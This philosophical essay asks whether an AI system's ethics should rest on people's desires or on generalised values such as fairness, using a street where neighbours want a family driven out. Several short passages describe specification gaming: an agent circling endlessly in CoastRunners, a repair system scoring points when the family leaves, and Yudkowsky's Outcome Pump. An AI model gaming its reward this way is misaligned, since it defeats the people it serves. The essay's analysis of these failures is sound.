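# Whether an AI System's Ethical Assumptions Should Be Traced to Desires or to Generalised Values

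## The question and the notions it uses

An AI system that acts on people's behalf is built on assumptions about what is good, though its designers may never have stated them. Somebody chose its goal, decided whose judgements it would learn from, or wrote its rules, and each of those choices favours some outcomes over others. In AI research, value alignment is the attempt to get these choices right, so that AI acts in line with human values. "Values" can mean whatever people want, or it can mean general standards such as fairness and honesty, which people apply to much more than what they want at the moment and which sometimes conflict with it. A designer has to decide which of these the system's assumptions should rest on.

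A city might let an AI system schedule repairs, issue parking permits and sort complaints on its residential streets. On one street, most of the residents want a family gone only because they dislike them. The family has broken no rule. The neighbours ask the system to help, for example by moving the family's repairs to the back of the queue and sending an inspector round at every opportunity.

A designer who starts from desires tells the system to find out what the street's residents want and bring about as much of it as possible. The neighbours' wish to be rid of the family counts, as does the family's wish to stay, and the outcome depends on how many people want each thing and how badly. A designer who starts from fair treatment tells the system to serve every household under the same rules, so it doesn't count the neighbours' wish at all. The two systems may well do the same thing if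 the family wants to stay badly enough. But if three more hostile households moved in, only the desire-based system would have to recalculate.

A designer who aims for fair treatment still has to decide what response is fair. If the family really does play loud music at three in the morning, "the same rules for everyone" requires some response but does not specify how severe it should be.

### Where the assumptions get in

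Ethical assumptions enter a system through its objective, through the feedback it learns from, and through written principles.

In most designs, the objective comes first. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical signal, its reward function. For the street, a reward function could give one point for every complaint closed within two days. This signal can drift from its purpose, because a family that moves away closes every complaint against it at once and so earns the system points. Gabriel gives the example of the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles indefinitely and never finished the race.

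Gabriel also doubts that the method is neutral between moral theories. An agent that maximises a total over time resembles act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights, by contrast, forbid doing certain things to a person, whatever the total. He thinks engineers may find it hard to make a system driven by an optimisation function respect rights dependably. If so, a designer who picks the method has favoured one kind of ethics before choosing any ethical content.

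Ethical assumptions also enter an AI system through feedback. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure. Researchers give a language model a prompt, the model produces two responses, and a human rater or another model picks the one that better meets the researchers' criteria. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such human judgements. The raters have their own assumptions, and their instructions add more. If raters for the street's system are told to pick the reply that is more helpful to the resident who wrote in, they will tend to reject a polite refusal. Developers have sometimes said openly whose judgement this is. Smart and colleagues quote the team that trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to follow instructions. The team described the model as aligned to "the stated preferences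 of a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Written principles are easier to see. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published research proposing that language models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many later papers adopted the formula. A principle for the street might be never to use a public service to drive a household out.

### Two senses of "traced to"

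Suppose the city council adopted that principle because it wants to avoid lawsuits. In one sense the principle traces to a desire, since the desire explains how the principle got into the system. Whether the desire also makes the principle right is a separate question.

Philosophers mark the difference by separating reasons that explain an action from reasons that justify it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and wishes to destroy them. His hatred and his wish explain the act but hardly justify it. According to a later edition of the entry, people deliberating about what to do look for justifying reasons, and a system that meets a case nobody foresaw has to do the same. Suppose a family with no means of going to court parks a caravan at the end of the street. The council's principle no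 longer applies if it rests only on the wish to avoid lawsuits, but it still applies if fair treatment justifies it.

The explanatory claim is easy to grant, since designers are people and most rules exist because somebody wanted something. The serious disagreement is about justification, because it doesn't follow that those desires make the rules right. Gabriel makes the related point that a study of what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because the people could be mistaken. A defender of desires can answer that we can at least discover what people desire, whereas people have no obvious reason to follow a standard unconnected with anything they care about.

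### Desires, preferences and values

A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case, which disposes a person to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant and keep coming back to it. The most widely held theory treats only the disposition to act as essential. But a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter without wanting to, so the theory's defenders say that a desire disposes a person to do whatever she *believes* will bring the thing about. Rival theories treat pleasure, attention or the appearance of goodness as essential instead. On the last of these, a desire already contains something close to a value judgement.

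A preference ranks one option above another. Nora can want tea without comparing it with anything, but she can only prefer it to something else, such as coffee. She can state her preference, or an observer can infer it from what she chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

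A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B)

where A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B. If a resident ranks a repaired road above an extra refuse collection, and the collection above no change, then 3, 2 and 1 make a utility function for her. So do 900, 2 and 1, because numbers of this kind record only the order. To measure strength, theorists from Frank Ramsey onwards have used gambles. Set the road at 1 and no change at 0. If she is indifferent between having the collection for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the road and a 70% chance of no change, the collection gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

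The technique assumes that she can compare any two options and that her rankings are never circular. Real people don't fully meet either assumption. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. The technique also provides no way to compare her 0.3 with her neighbour's 0.3, which is a problem for anyone who wants to satisfy the strongest desires across a group of people.

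A value is a standard a person uses to judge options, including her own desires, as better or worse. A neighbour who wants the family next door gone but thinks it unfair to push them out has a desire that conflicts with a value. Psychologists describe values similarly. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a plan for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2023) describes them as beliefs tied to feeling that serve as standards across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, with family and with strangers.

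Schwartz complains that many surveys miss this by asking about current issues. He cites a test of a widely used questionnaire that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high. Different values can also lead to the same preference. Somebody who ranks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government, and a system that records only the ranking will treat the two alike.

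### Two ways of being general

Values are general across cases, across persons, or both. Schwartz includes power in his list of ten basic values and defines it partly as "control or dominance over people and resources". A man who values power may pursue it in the office, at home and in politics, so it is general across cases, but it is not general across persons because he does not want his rivals to have it. A rule that nobody may park on the verge of a particular street treats all persons alike but covers only one kind of act in one place.

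A value is generalised when a person applies it both to a whole class of cases, including new ones, and to other people as well as herself. Fair treatment is a generalised value for a neighbour who demands prompt repairs for another family's house as well as her own.

Both kinds of generality leave much unsettled. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, observes that "Tell the truth" does not prescribe what to say, to whom or when. Principles constrain action without picking out a single act. They can therefore fit differing cases, but a designer who writes "treat every household fairly" still leaves the system a good deal to judge. On generality across persons, Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, held that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that whoever judges one case must judge every relevantly similar case the same way, no matter who occupies which role. He took this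 to be a thesis of logic and denied that anything substantially moral follows from it. A neighbour who wants to drive out someone the street dislikes meets the requirement if he sincerely accepts that the street may drive him out should it come to dislike him.

In value learning, a machine infers what people value from evidence, so a designer does not have to write any of these standards down. For example, a system might study the order in which experienced caretakers make repairs and infer that they prioritise burst pipes over peeling paint. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Gabriel points out that somebody still has to choose the evidence and decide whether to include the conduct of people who are plainly unethical.

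### What a system could aim at

Gabriel distinguishes six things that designers might align a system with. Much of the vocabulary needed here comes from this list, which includes several positions between following orders and following a moral standard.

| Target | What the system does | On the street | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Moves the family's repairs to the back of the queue, as the neighbours asked | Literalism: King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
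| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Grasps that the neighbours want the family to leave, and looks for a way that works | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers | Notices who avoids whom, and acts on it unasked | People prefer things that harm themselves or others, or settle for too little |
| Informed preferences or desires | What the person would want if rational and informed | Asks whether the neighbours would still want this if they knew the family better | Full information is compatible with cruel ends |
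| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | Asks what would make the residents' lives go better | Something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it, as with theft |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Asks what treatment the city owes the family | Which values, and who selects them? |

The neighbours' wish is a hostile desire, meaning a desire that another person be harmed, excluded or thwarted. Gabriel says that some preferences are malicious in this way. He also warns about adaptive preferences, which have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get. If the family has learned to expect little from any street it lives on, its members may ask for little, and a system that follows their requests will give them little.

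Interests are neither desires nor values, since what is good for a person may be something she neither wants nor uses as a standard. Gabriel favours principles, partly because they can leave people free to direct a system within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. He uses "values" to mean facts about what is good or bad, a slightly different sense from the psychologist's, and allows that philosophers dispute whether there are any such facts. He concedes that in practice designers can only align a system with somebody's *beliefs* about value, so he too ends up relying on standards that people hold.

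A review by Smart and colleagues suggests that alignment researchers have mostly not drawn these distinctions. The reviewers started from four influential papers on training models with feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two of the reviewers read each paper and scored it against a list of questions. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe "values", 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% use utility maximisation as part of the technical method, and only 9% take principles as the basis of values.

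The choice of sample partly explains that result, since papers that cite work on learning from preferences will tend to be about preferences. The reviewers also find the 87% unsurprising, because utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the figures don't cover later work.

Smart and colleagues put average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. The 82% and 87% findings are more reliable, with raw agreement of about 85% on each question. The finding that most papers leave "values" undefined is less reliable. Annotators agreed on 75% of those judgements, but Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, is only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

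Researchers do seem to be in the habit of replacing values with preferences, at least in work that grew out of feedback training. How much this matters depends on whether a value contains anything that a desire lacks. If valuing fairness is just one way of wanting something, these researchers may have lost little by doing this.

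## Whether valuing something is a kind of desiring it

Ruth is the neighbour who wants the family gone but thinks it unfair to push them out. A sceptic might say that she has two desires, to be rid of the family and to be fair, and that "value" is just a grand name for the second. If so, values are themselves desires, and a designer can't choose between the two but can only decide which desires to build on.

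### The Humean argument

The best-known argument for this view descends from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A modern version runs as follows:

1. Nobody acts without a desire. Beliefs only steer a person towards what she already wants.
2. Values move people to act. If Ruth values fairness, she will sometimes act fairly because of it.
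3. So valuing something involves desiring it.
4. Valuing involves nothing more than desires, together with ordinary beliefs about the facts.
5. So values are a class of desires.

Elizabeth Anscombe's example of two shopping lists helps explain why action needs a desire. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper corrects the basket. Beliefs work like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. Ruth could know everything about the family and the council's procedures and still do nothing, because nothing she knows gives her a goal.

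This makes it plausible that whoever acts has a desire, but it leaves open where the desire came from. Suppose Ruth learns that a petition would force the family out of their home, judges that this is a reason not to sign, and therefore comes to want not to sign. Thomas Nagel called such desires motivated, because the person's reasons produce them. R. Jay Wallace grants that reasons move rational people, but argues that Humean conclusions follow only if we also assume that all motivation traces to desires that reason doesn't guide. The reviewer of his essay collection *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees. A Humean will say that Ruth must already have cared about not making people homeless. Perhaps she did, but if the only evidence for this earlier desire is that the judgement moved her, the Humean has assumed the point at issue.

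Scanlon (2002), an opponent of Hume, provides a better case for him. In *Reasons and Passions*, he says that he and his wife both see that exercise would improve their health and that this is a reason to do it, but she has a strong desire to exercise and he has none. Scanlon explains the difference by attention. He says the prospect of better health keeps presenting itself to her as a reason, and that this prospect is what moves her. But her attention, whatever it consists in, is something more than the judgement they share, and that judgement alone hasn't given him any wish to exercise.

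Values usually move people, but there may be exceptions. A woman in a deep depression can still think her work with refugees is worthwhile but feel no inclination to do it. If she still values the work, then valuing can occur without desire. The Humean can reply that she no longer values it, because valuing something takes more than thinking it worthwhile. The Humean can also claim only that values *normally* move people. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply that every case of valuing involves a desire.

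Even if valuing something always involves desiring it, it might involve something else as well. Anger involves both wanting to hit back and thinking that somebody has done wrong, so nobody would call it merely a desire. The claim that valuing involves nothing more than desires and factual beliefs therefore needs its own defence. Frankfurt and Lewis try to defend it by explaining valuing in terms of desires alone. Watson, Taylor and Scanlon think that valuing requires a judgement about what is worth wanting.

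### Wanting and being attracted

"Nobody acts without a desire" is also ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses Justin Gosling's example of a man who has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, and he reluctantly goes to sit with him. He goes freely, so it seems that he must have wanted to go more than he wanted the walk, yet he can truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all.

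Heathwood concludes that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, wanting something is being disposed to act to get it, and the strength of the desire depends on which alternatives one would choose it over. In the genuine-attraction sense, wanting something is finding it appealing and being at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and the strength of the desire is the strength of the attraction. Gosling wanted to make the visit only in the behavioural sense.

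In the behavioural sense of "desire", nobody acts voluntarily without one, but this is true by definition. Gosling's sense of duty counts as a desire just because he acted on it. If "desire" means attraction, Gosling's afternoon is a counterexample. A Humean can respond by using the behavioural sense, and then values that move people do count as desires. But this adds little, since it only repeats that such values dispose people to act. Ruth's commitment to fairness might still differ from her hunger in every other way.

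Heathwood is writing about well-being. He holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied, and he wants to defend this view against some difficult cases. In one, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You claim to be full, let your friend have it, and go on preferring that outcome all evening. A simple desire theory implies that you served your own interest, because you got what you most wanted, but you plainly gave something up. In another case, from Derek Parfit, a drug makes you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose. The desire is not unpleasant in itself, the dose gives no pleasure, and you have ample supplies. Your days now contain far more satisfied desires, but it is hard to believe that they are better.

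Heathwood's solution is to count only genuine attraction. You were attracted to eating the pizza yourself, so you lost by giving it away. Similarly, a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense at every moment, which is not to smoke, but he has a miserable month. The theory can now explain why without replacing anybody's actual desires with better-informed ones.

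Choices reveal behavioural desires but are a much poorer guide to attraction, which is partly why economists have preferred the behavioural sense of "desire". Heathwood replies that making welfare easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare more likely to be true.

But Heathwood's distinction doesn't separate Ruth's desires from her values. If she longs for the family to go and feels only a joyless commitment to fairness, she is attracted to getting rid of them and merely disposed to be fair. Heathwood can accept this because he is asking what is good for Ruth, and he is inclined to count desires whatever they are about. A system that runs the street also has to consider how its decisions affect the family.

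### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) sorts desires using only other desires. Sider summarises the definitions in a teaching handout, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will, and a wanton is somebody who has no second-order volitions because he doesn't care which desires move him. Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. According to another set of teaching notes, *Frankfurt's Theory*, someone may want to do something even though she detects no feeling about it and is unaware of wanting it.

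The idea Frankfurt used in writing about free will also yields an account of valuing, which Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith set out in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014). Roughly, a person values what she desires if she also wants that desire to lead her to act, and has no still higher-order aversion to wanting this. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, so he desires the drug without valuing it. Ruth values fairness if she wants to act on her wish to be fair rather than her wish to be rid of the family, and has no aversion to wanting this.

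Gary Watson raised the standard objection in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is just another desire, so adding one to a conflict does not resolve it. Suppose Ruth wants her fairness to win, but is also tired of being a pushover and half wants to stop wanting that. A third-order desire could settle which side she is on, but she could have doubts about that desire too. Being higher-order does not explain why a desire should have more authority, or why the addict's wish to be clean should represent him better than his craving does.

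Frankfurt's best reply is that people can stop appealing to ever higher-order desires without stopping arbitrarily. He compares this to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same answer twice may stop, because she has reason to think that further checks would agree. Similarly, Ruth can commit herself decisively to fairness when she has no reason to expect further reflection to change her mind. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt answered Watson by treating this commitment as a decision made for a reason.

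The reply deals with the regress, but it somewhat weakens the idea that valuing consists of desires alone. If Ruth's commitment has authority because she had good reason to make it, the authority comes from her reason, and it hardly matters that the commitment is of a higher order. Frankfurt could say instead that she only needs to be satisfied with her second-order desire. But people are satisfied with their desires for all sorts of reasons, including never having thought about them. A neighbour who hates the family, wants to act on his hatred and has never had any doubts would easily meet the condition.

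In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis defined valuing more simply, as desiring to desire. He too was thinking of an addict who desires his high and hates himself for it. Lewis then explained what is *really* valuable in terms of what people would value after imagining it fully. This makes his theory one of idealised desires, but his account of valuing doesn't depend on that addition.

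Frankfurt had already described a hard case for Lewis's view. A doctor who treats addicts thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave their drug. He wants to have the craving but doesn't want to take the drug, so he desires to desire it without valuing it at all. Frankfurt's own account handles this case well, because the doctor doesn't want the craving to lead to action. A defender of Lewis can reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping patients, and that valuing something requires wanting the desire for its own sake.

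That seems a fair repair. But Watson had raised a difficulty in the opposite direction against Frankfurt. When people decide what to do, they mostly ask which course of action is worth taking and don't think about their own desires. A mother who values her daughter's happiness wants the girl to be happy, but she may never have formed a desire about that desire. Lewis's defender has to say that she would want to keep that desire if asked. But then the second-order desire looks more like a result of her valuing than like what the valuing consists in.

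### Judgements of worth

Watson instead separates valuing from wanting. A person's *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. Her *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do. The two systems overlap, and Watson follows Plato in thinking that judging something good can itself produce a desire for it. But people also want things they see no good in. The unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug more than anything while judging that he should leave it alone.

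Watson's more disturbing example is a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She sees nothing to be said for drowning the child, so it isn't something she values slightly but her other values outweigh. If a designer recorded the urge as a weak preference, it could in principle be added to other weak preferences until the total favoured drowning. On Watson's account, the urge adds nothing to the case for drowning the child, however strong it gets.

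Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for Watson. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and finds that he can't do it. If Huck's values are what he judges best, then he values returning Jim to his owner, and his loyalty to Jim is an unruly urge. But most readers think his loyalty shows what he really cares about. Watson later conceded that he had identified valuing too closely with judging something good. A person can throw herself without regret into something thrilling that she doesn't consider best.

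Dale Dorsey ties valuing to a narrower belief, that the thing valued is good for the person who values it. Because Dorsey also uses valuing to explain what is good for a person, his account faces a charge of circularity, and Bruckner doubts in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that he escapes it. Even if he does, the definition doesn't fit Ruth, who may value fair treatment for the family while believing that it does her no good.

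Charles Taylor agrees with Frankfurt that people evaluate their own desires, but distinguishes two ways of doing so. In *weak evaluation*, a person compares what she would get. Somebody choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south may simply go where she feels like going. In *strong evaluation*, she judges the worth of the desires themselves, using contrasts such as noble and base or brave and cowardly. Ruth might refrain from signing the petition because the row would spoil her summer, or because she thinks spite is petty. If the row is all that bothers her, a system that could remove the family quietly would solve her problem. If she thinks spite petty, it would not. (Some alignment researchers now use Taylor's distinction when they ask people about their values.)

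Taylor's account explains better than Lewis's why values feel as if they have authority over desires. But it may be too demanding, since a man can value his orchids without thinking less of people who find orchids dull. Strong evaluation can also go badly wrong. A neighbour whose sense of honour led him to judge mercy contemptible and revenge noble would be as strong an evaluator as Ruth.

Scanlon reverses the question by treating desire as a kind of evaluation. He distinguishes between something's *seeming* to be a reason, the person's *assessing* whether it is one, and her *opting* for one of several things she has good reason to do. Having a desire, in the ordinary sense, involves something's seeming to be a reason. When he wants a second piece of chocolate cake, the taste strikes him as a reason to eat it. Desires are subject to reasons in the sense that the person can judge that what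 struck her as a reason isn't one.

Scanlon's best example is a teacher who strongly desires that a certain pupil not get a leading part in the school play, because her father is his hated rival and he can't bear the thought of the man's pleasure. The teacher judges that this is no reason to deny her the part, but it keeps striking him as one. Scanlon contrasts him with a sailor who wants to reach the harbour and meets a contrary tide. The tide gets in the sailor's way but involves no claim that he could reject, whereas the teacher's desire involves the false claim that the father's pleasure counts against giving the girl the part.

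If Scanlon is right, anyone who traces a system's ethics to desires is already tracing it to apparent reasons, some of which the person who has the desires would reject. Warren Quinn's radio example is a hard case for Scanlon. It describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want music or company, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Many philosophers would call his disposition a desire, but it involves no apparent reason. Scanlon admits that an addict could similarly feel an urge to take a drug while seeing no reason to take it, and says only that this would be unusual. Such urges probably are unusual among people's everyday wants. A Humean may still suspect that "seeming to be a reason" is just what a desire feels like. The disagreement is then about whether someone who has all her facts right can be mistaken in what she wants.

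### Values as sources of reward

Some AI researchers have looked for a definition in how brains learn. Reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, distinguishes reward from value. A reward comes at a particular moment, while a *value function* predicts how much reward will follow a situation. A chess program may get no reward for taking a pawn, but the resulting position has a high value if it usually leads to a win.

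Kaj Sotala applied this to people in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a 2016 paper about machines that learn human values. Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference is insufficient. He proposes instead that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying a feeling that depends on the context. If honesty has generally turned out well for Ruth, the idea of it will feel good to her, though perhaps less so when an honest answer would hurt her mother's feelings.

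On this proposal, researchers could hope to find values in people's heads, which is harder to imagine for Watson's judgements of what is best. But the thought of an empty house next door feels good to Ruth too, so by the same test it encodes a value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a value more broadly still, as a pair ⟨*o*, *v*⟩, where *o* is an outcome and *v* is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if she encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. The pairs for world peace and for scratching an itch differ only in the outcome and the number.

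Two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, argued about much the same point on the online forum LessWrong. Byrnes, who works from neuroscience, objected to the definition of values in Wentworth's post *What Is the Alignment Problem*. Wentworth's idea is that the brain treats a person's stream of pleasant and unpleasant signals as evidence of what is valuable. If good feelings keep turning up around sports cars and nothing else accounts for them, the brain infers that sports cars are valuable. A person's values are thus the deeper sources of reward that she infers, and she can be wrong about them. In Wentworth's model, most people avoid heroin, even though it would provide plenty of reward, because they suspect that it interferes with the signal.

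Byrnes thought that Wentworth's definition still described desires. He suggested asking someone on the street for ten everyday cases in which her desires and her values differ, and predicted that the definition would match the desires. When Wentworth answered that desires tend to be short-sighted and values longer-term or deeper, Byrnes offered two examples. He desires to scratch his itchy nose but doesn't really value scratching it, yet Wentworth's model must score scratching positively, since otherwise nobody would do it. He both desires and values peace and justice, so that example doesn't distinguish the two. Desires can also be long-term, such as the desire to be a father someday.

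Byrnes suggests that people value something when they are motivated both by the thing and by the idea of themselves doing it. A man who is late for work likes the feel of the pillow but dislikes the idea of himself still lying there, so he desires to stay in bed without valuing it. Wentworth agreed that this kind of reflection is central to values, but maintained that scratching an itch is still a value, though not a very important one. Byrnes replied that he would be as happy for an AI to stop his nose from itching as he would be to scratch it, but he would not be happy for it to deal with his wish for children by removing the wish.

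A designer could test whether a desire reflects a value by asking whether the person would accept losing the desire instead of satisfying it. The test wouldn't always work, because a keen eater might refuse a pill that ended her appetite even if she didn't consider eating one of her values.

Another commenter held that the man in bed has conflicting values and that people who admit to acting against their values only mean they dislike how the conflict turned out. The commenter also warned that people tend to give the respectable answer when asked about their values. In a separate thread, Wentworth conceded that people sometimes do things they know at the time go against their values. He tentatively concluded that neither values nor people's estimates of them directly drive decisions from moment to moment, which counts against the simplest version of the Humean premise that values move people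 to act.

Byrnes's definition suits the Humean better, since it still treats a value as a motivation, but one that also appeals to the person when she pictures herself acting on it. But he doesn't believe that a real inner judge approves some motivations and disowns others. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, he argues that the "Active Self" to which people attribute their wants corresponds to nothing real. Applying his test to Ruth would therefore show how she pictures herself.

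### What a designer would record

Suppose the city wants its system to record what matters to Ruth. She once signed a petition against the family and now regrets it. The designer would record different things about her depending on which account they followed.

| Account | What the designer records about Ruth | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Desire in the behavioural sense | What she chooses, including her signature on the petition | Habit and duty look the same as enthusiasm |
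| Desire as attraction (Heathwood) | How much a quiet street, or a fair one, appeals to her | A joyless commitment to fairness hardly registers |
| Frankfurt | Which of her desires she wants to act on, and whether she is content with that | She may never have thought about it |
| Lewis | Which desires she wants to have for their own sake | She may want a desire only as a means, like the doctor |
| Watson | What she judges best, however she feels | Her judgement may be worse than her feelings, as with Huck |
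| Taylor | Which of her motives she considers decent or petty | Tastes and hobbies are left out |
| Scanlon | What strikes her as a reason, and whether she accepts it on reflection | Bare urges don't fit |
| Sotala | How the ideas of fairness and of an empty house feel to her in different settings | Pleasant spite counts as a value |
| Wentworth | What her good and bad experiences suggest she values, including her regret | She and the designer could both infer the wrong source |
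| Byrnes | Whether she likes the idea of herself doing it | Vanity and the wish to look respectable |

For Ruth, most of these records would show that she cares about fairness in a way that she doesn't care about getting rid of the family, which improves on counting her signature. Her neighbour Colin is a harder case. He hates the family, wants to go on hating them, judges that the street would be better without them and considers tolerance a weakness. He also enjoys thinking of himself as the man who finally got them out. Frankfurt, Lewis, Watson, Taylor and Byrnes would all have the designer record his hostility as something he values. On Scanlon's view, the designer could add that Colin is mistaken about his reasons, but would need a standard other than Colin's own judgement to say so.

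## How satisfying desires literally can endorse what a value forbids

Colin asks the city's system to get the family off his street. If the system demolished the whole street, it would have taken his words literally and missed what he wanted. If it made the family lose their home and changed nothing else, it would have understood him perfectly and satisfied his desire literally. A better understanding of what Colin wants would prevent the first fault but not the second.

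### Literal words and literal desires

King Midas got the golden touch he asked for but not what he wanted, since he had also hoped to eat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how hard it is to state a desire completely. In its example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre. The pump also has a button for users to press if they regret the result, and it avoids futures in which anyone presses it. This safeguard fails because a falling beam kills you before you can reach the button.

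You could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Adding more conditions won't solve this, because you also care about her health, her state of mind and even the family dog, and you can't foresee which of these will matter. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the standards you would use to judge the result.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes a similar point about optimisation, in a passage Heather Roff quotes on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. If a system's goal depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a system scored on the number of repairs per day might never send a van to the house furthest from the depot.

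Understanding what people meant would not by itself prevent a system from making such mistakes. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes better than her own family does without trying to fulfil them. A system could likewise predict which results its designers would deplore and still pursue the goal they gave it, if that goal didn't depend on what they deplored. The designers could tell it to adopt a better goal once it was clever enough to find one, but they would still have to specify in advance what counts as better, and the system would follow whatever they had specified. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky complains that people have misread his story as a claim that machines would struggle to understand human values. He meant it to show how much a machine's goals would have to contain for it to pursue what people want.

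Suppose the designers succeed, so that the system correctly identifies what Colin wants and aims to bring it about. Colin has thought about the consequences and would be delighted if the family went. A system that gets rid of them has understood him correctly, but it treats his wanting something as a sufficient reason to do it, whatever it is. Yudkowsky's remedy for the first fault could make matters worse, since a device that shared all of Colin's standards would drive the family out without waiting for him to ask.

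Roff worries that an AI system could satisfy a desire too literally or serve a harmful one. She imagines a "BFF app", a personal assistant that learns what its user values and pursues it. It might clear all the meetings from a stressed user's diary, including those she needed to attend. It would do far more harm if the user were misanthropic and the app learned to serve her misanthropy. Roff concludes that such an assistant must sometimes refuse, and that this requires some grasp of rights and obligations.

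A reader of the blog replied that real people's preferences include the well-being of others, except in cases of extreme narcissism, so a system that ignored the community would do things that even its own user would find unacceptable. The reader is right about Ruth, who thinks it unfair to push the family out. But Colin could disregard one household's well-being without being a narcissist, since he may be generous to everyone else on the street.

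### Adding up the street

A defender of desires can say that Colin's wish counts, but so does everybody else's. On this view the system should choose the outcome that satisfies the greatest total strength of desire. For an outcome x and n people, the total is

S(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x)

where s₁(x) is the strength of the first person's desires that x would satisfy, and so on. Suppose that nine residents each want the family out at strength 2, while the family's four members each want to stay at strength 4:

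S(family leaves) = 9 × 2 = 18

S(family stays) = 4 × 4 = 16

The rule evicts them. If each of the four wanted to stay at strength 5, the second total would be 20 and the rule would let them stay. The verdict changes at a strength of 4.5. Fair treatment requires the same verdict in both cases, because the family has broken no rule, however strongly they want to stay.

Many decisions should take into account how many people want something and how strongly, such as which road the city resurfaces when it can do only one this year. The objection is that the family's home should not depend on the same kind of total. Even at strength 5, two more hostile neighbours would bring the total for eviction to 22.

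The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which a prejudiced majority finds even the knowledge of a small minority's presence disagreeable. Removing the minority may then satisfy more desire than it frustrates. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) examines the best-known utilitarian reply, R. M. Hare's. Hare granted that if the Nazis' desire to be rid of Jews had outweighed all the suffering involved, it ought to have been satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazis had such intense desires. He also argued that people's horror at such a far-fetched case proves little, because they form their moral convictions for ordinary life.

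Chang answers that the desires needn't be unrealistically intense. For any strength of hatred and any amount of suffering, there is some ratio of persecutors to victims at which the total favours persecution. If each member of the family wanted to stay at strength 1,000, it would take 2,001 people who wanted them out at strength 2 to outweigh them. Hostile desires also don't have to outweigh the victims' desires by themselves, because counting them might change the outcome of a close decision about segregation or immigration, and such decisions are realistic.

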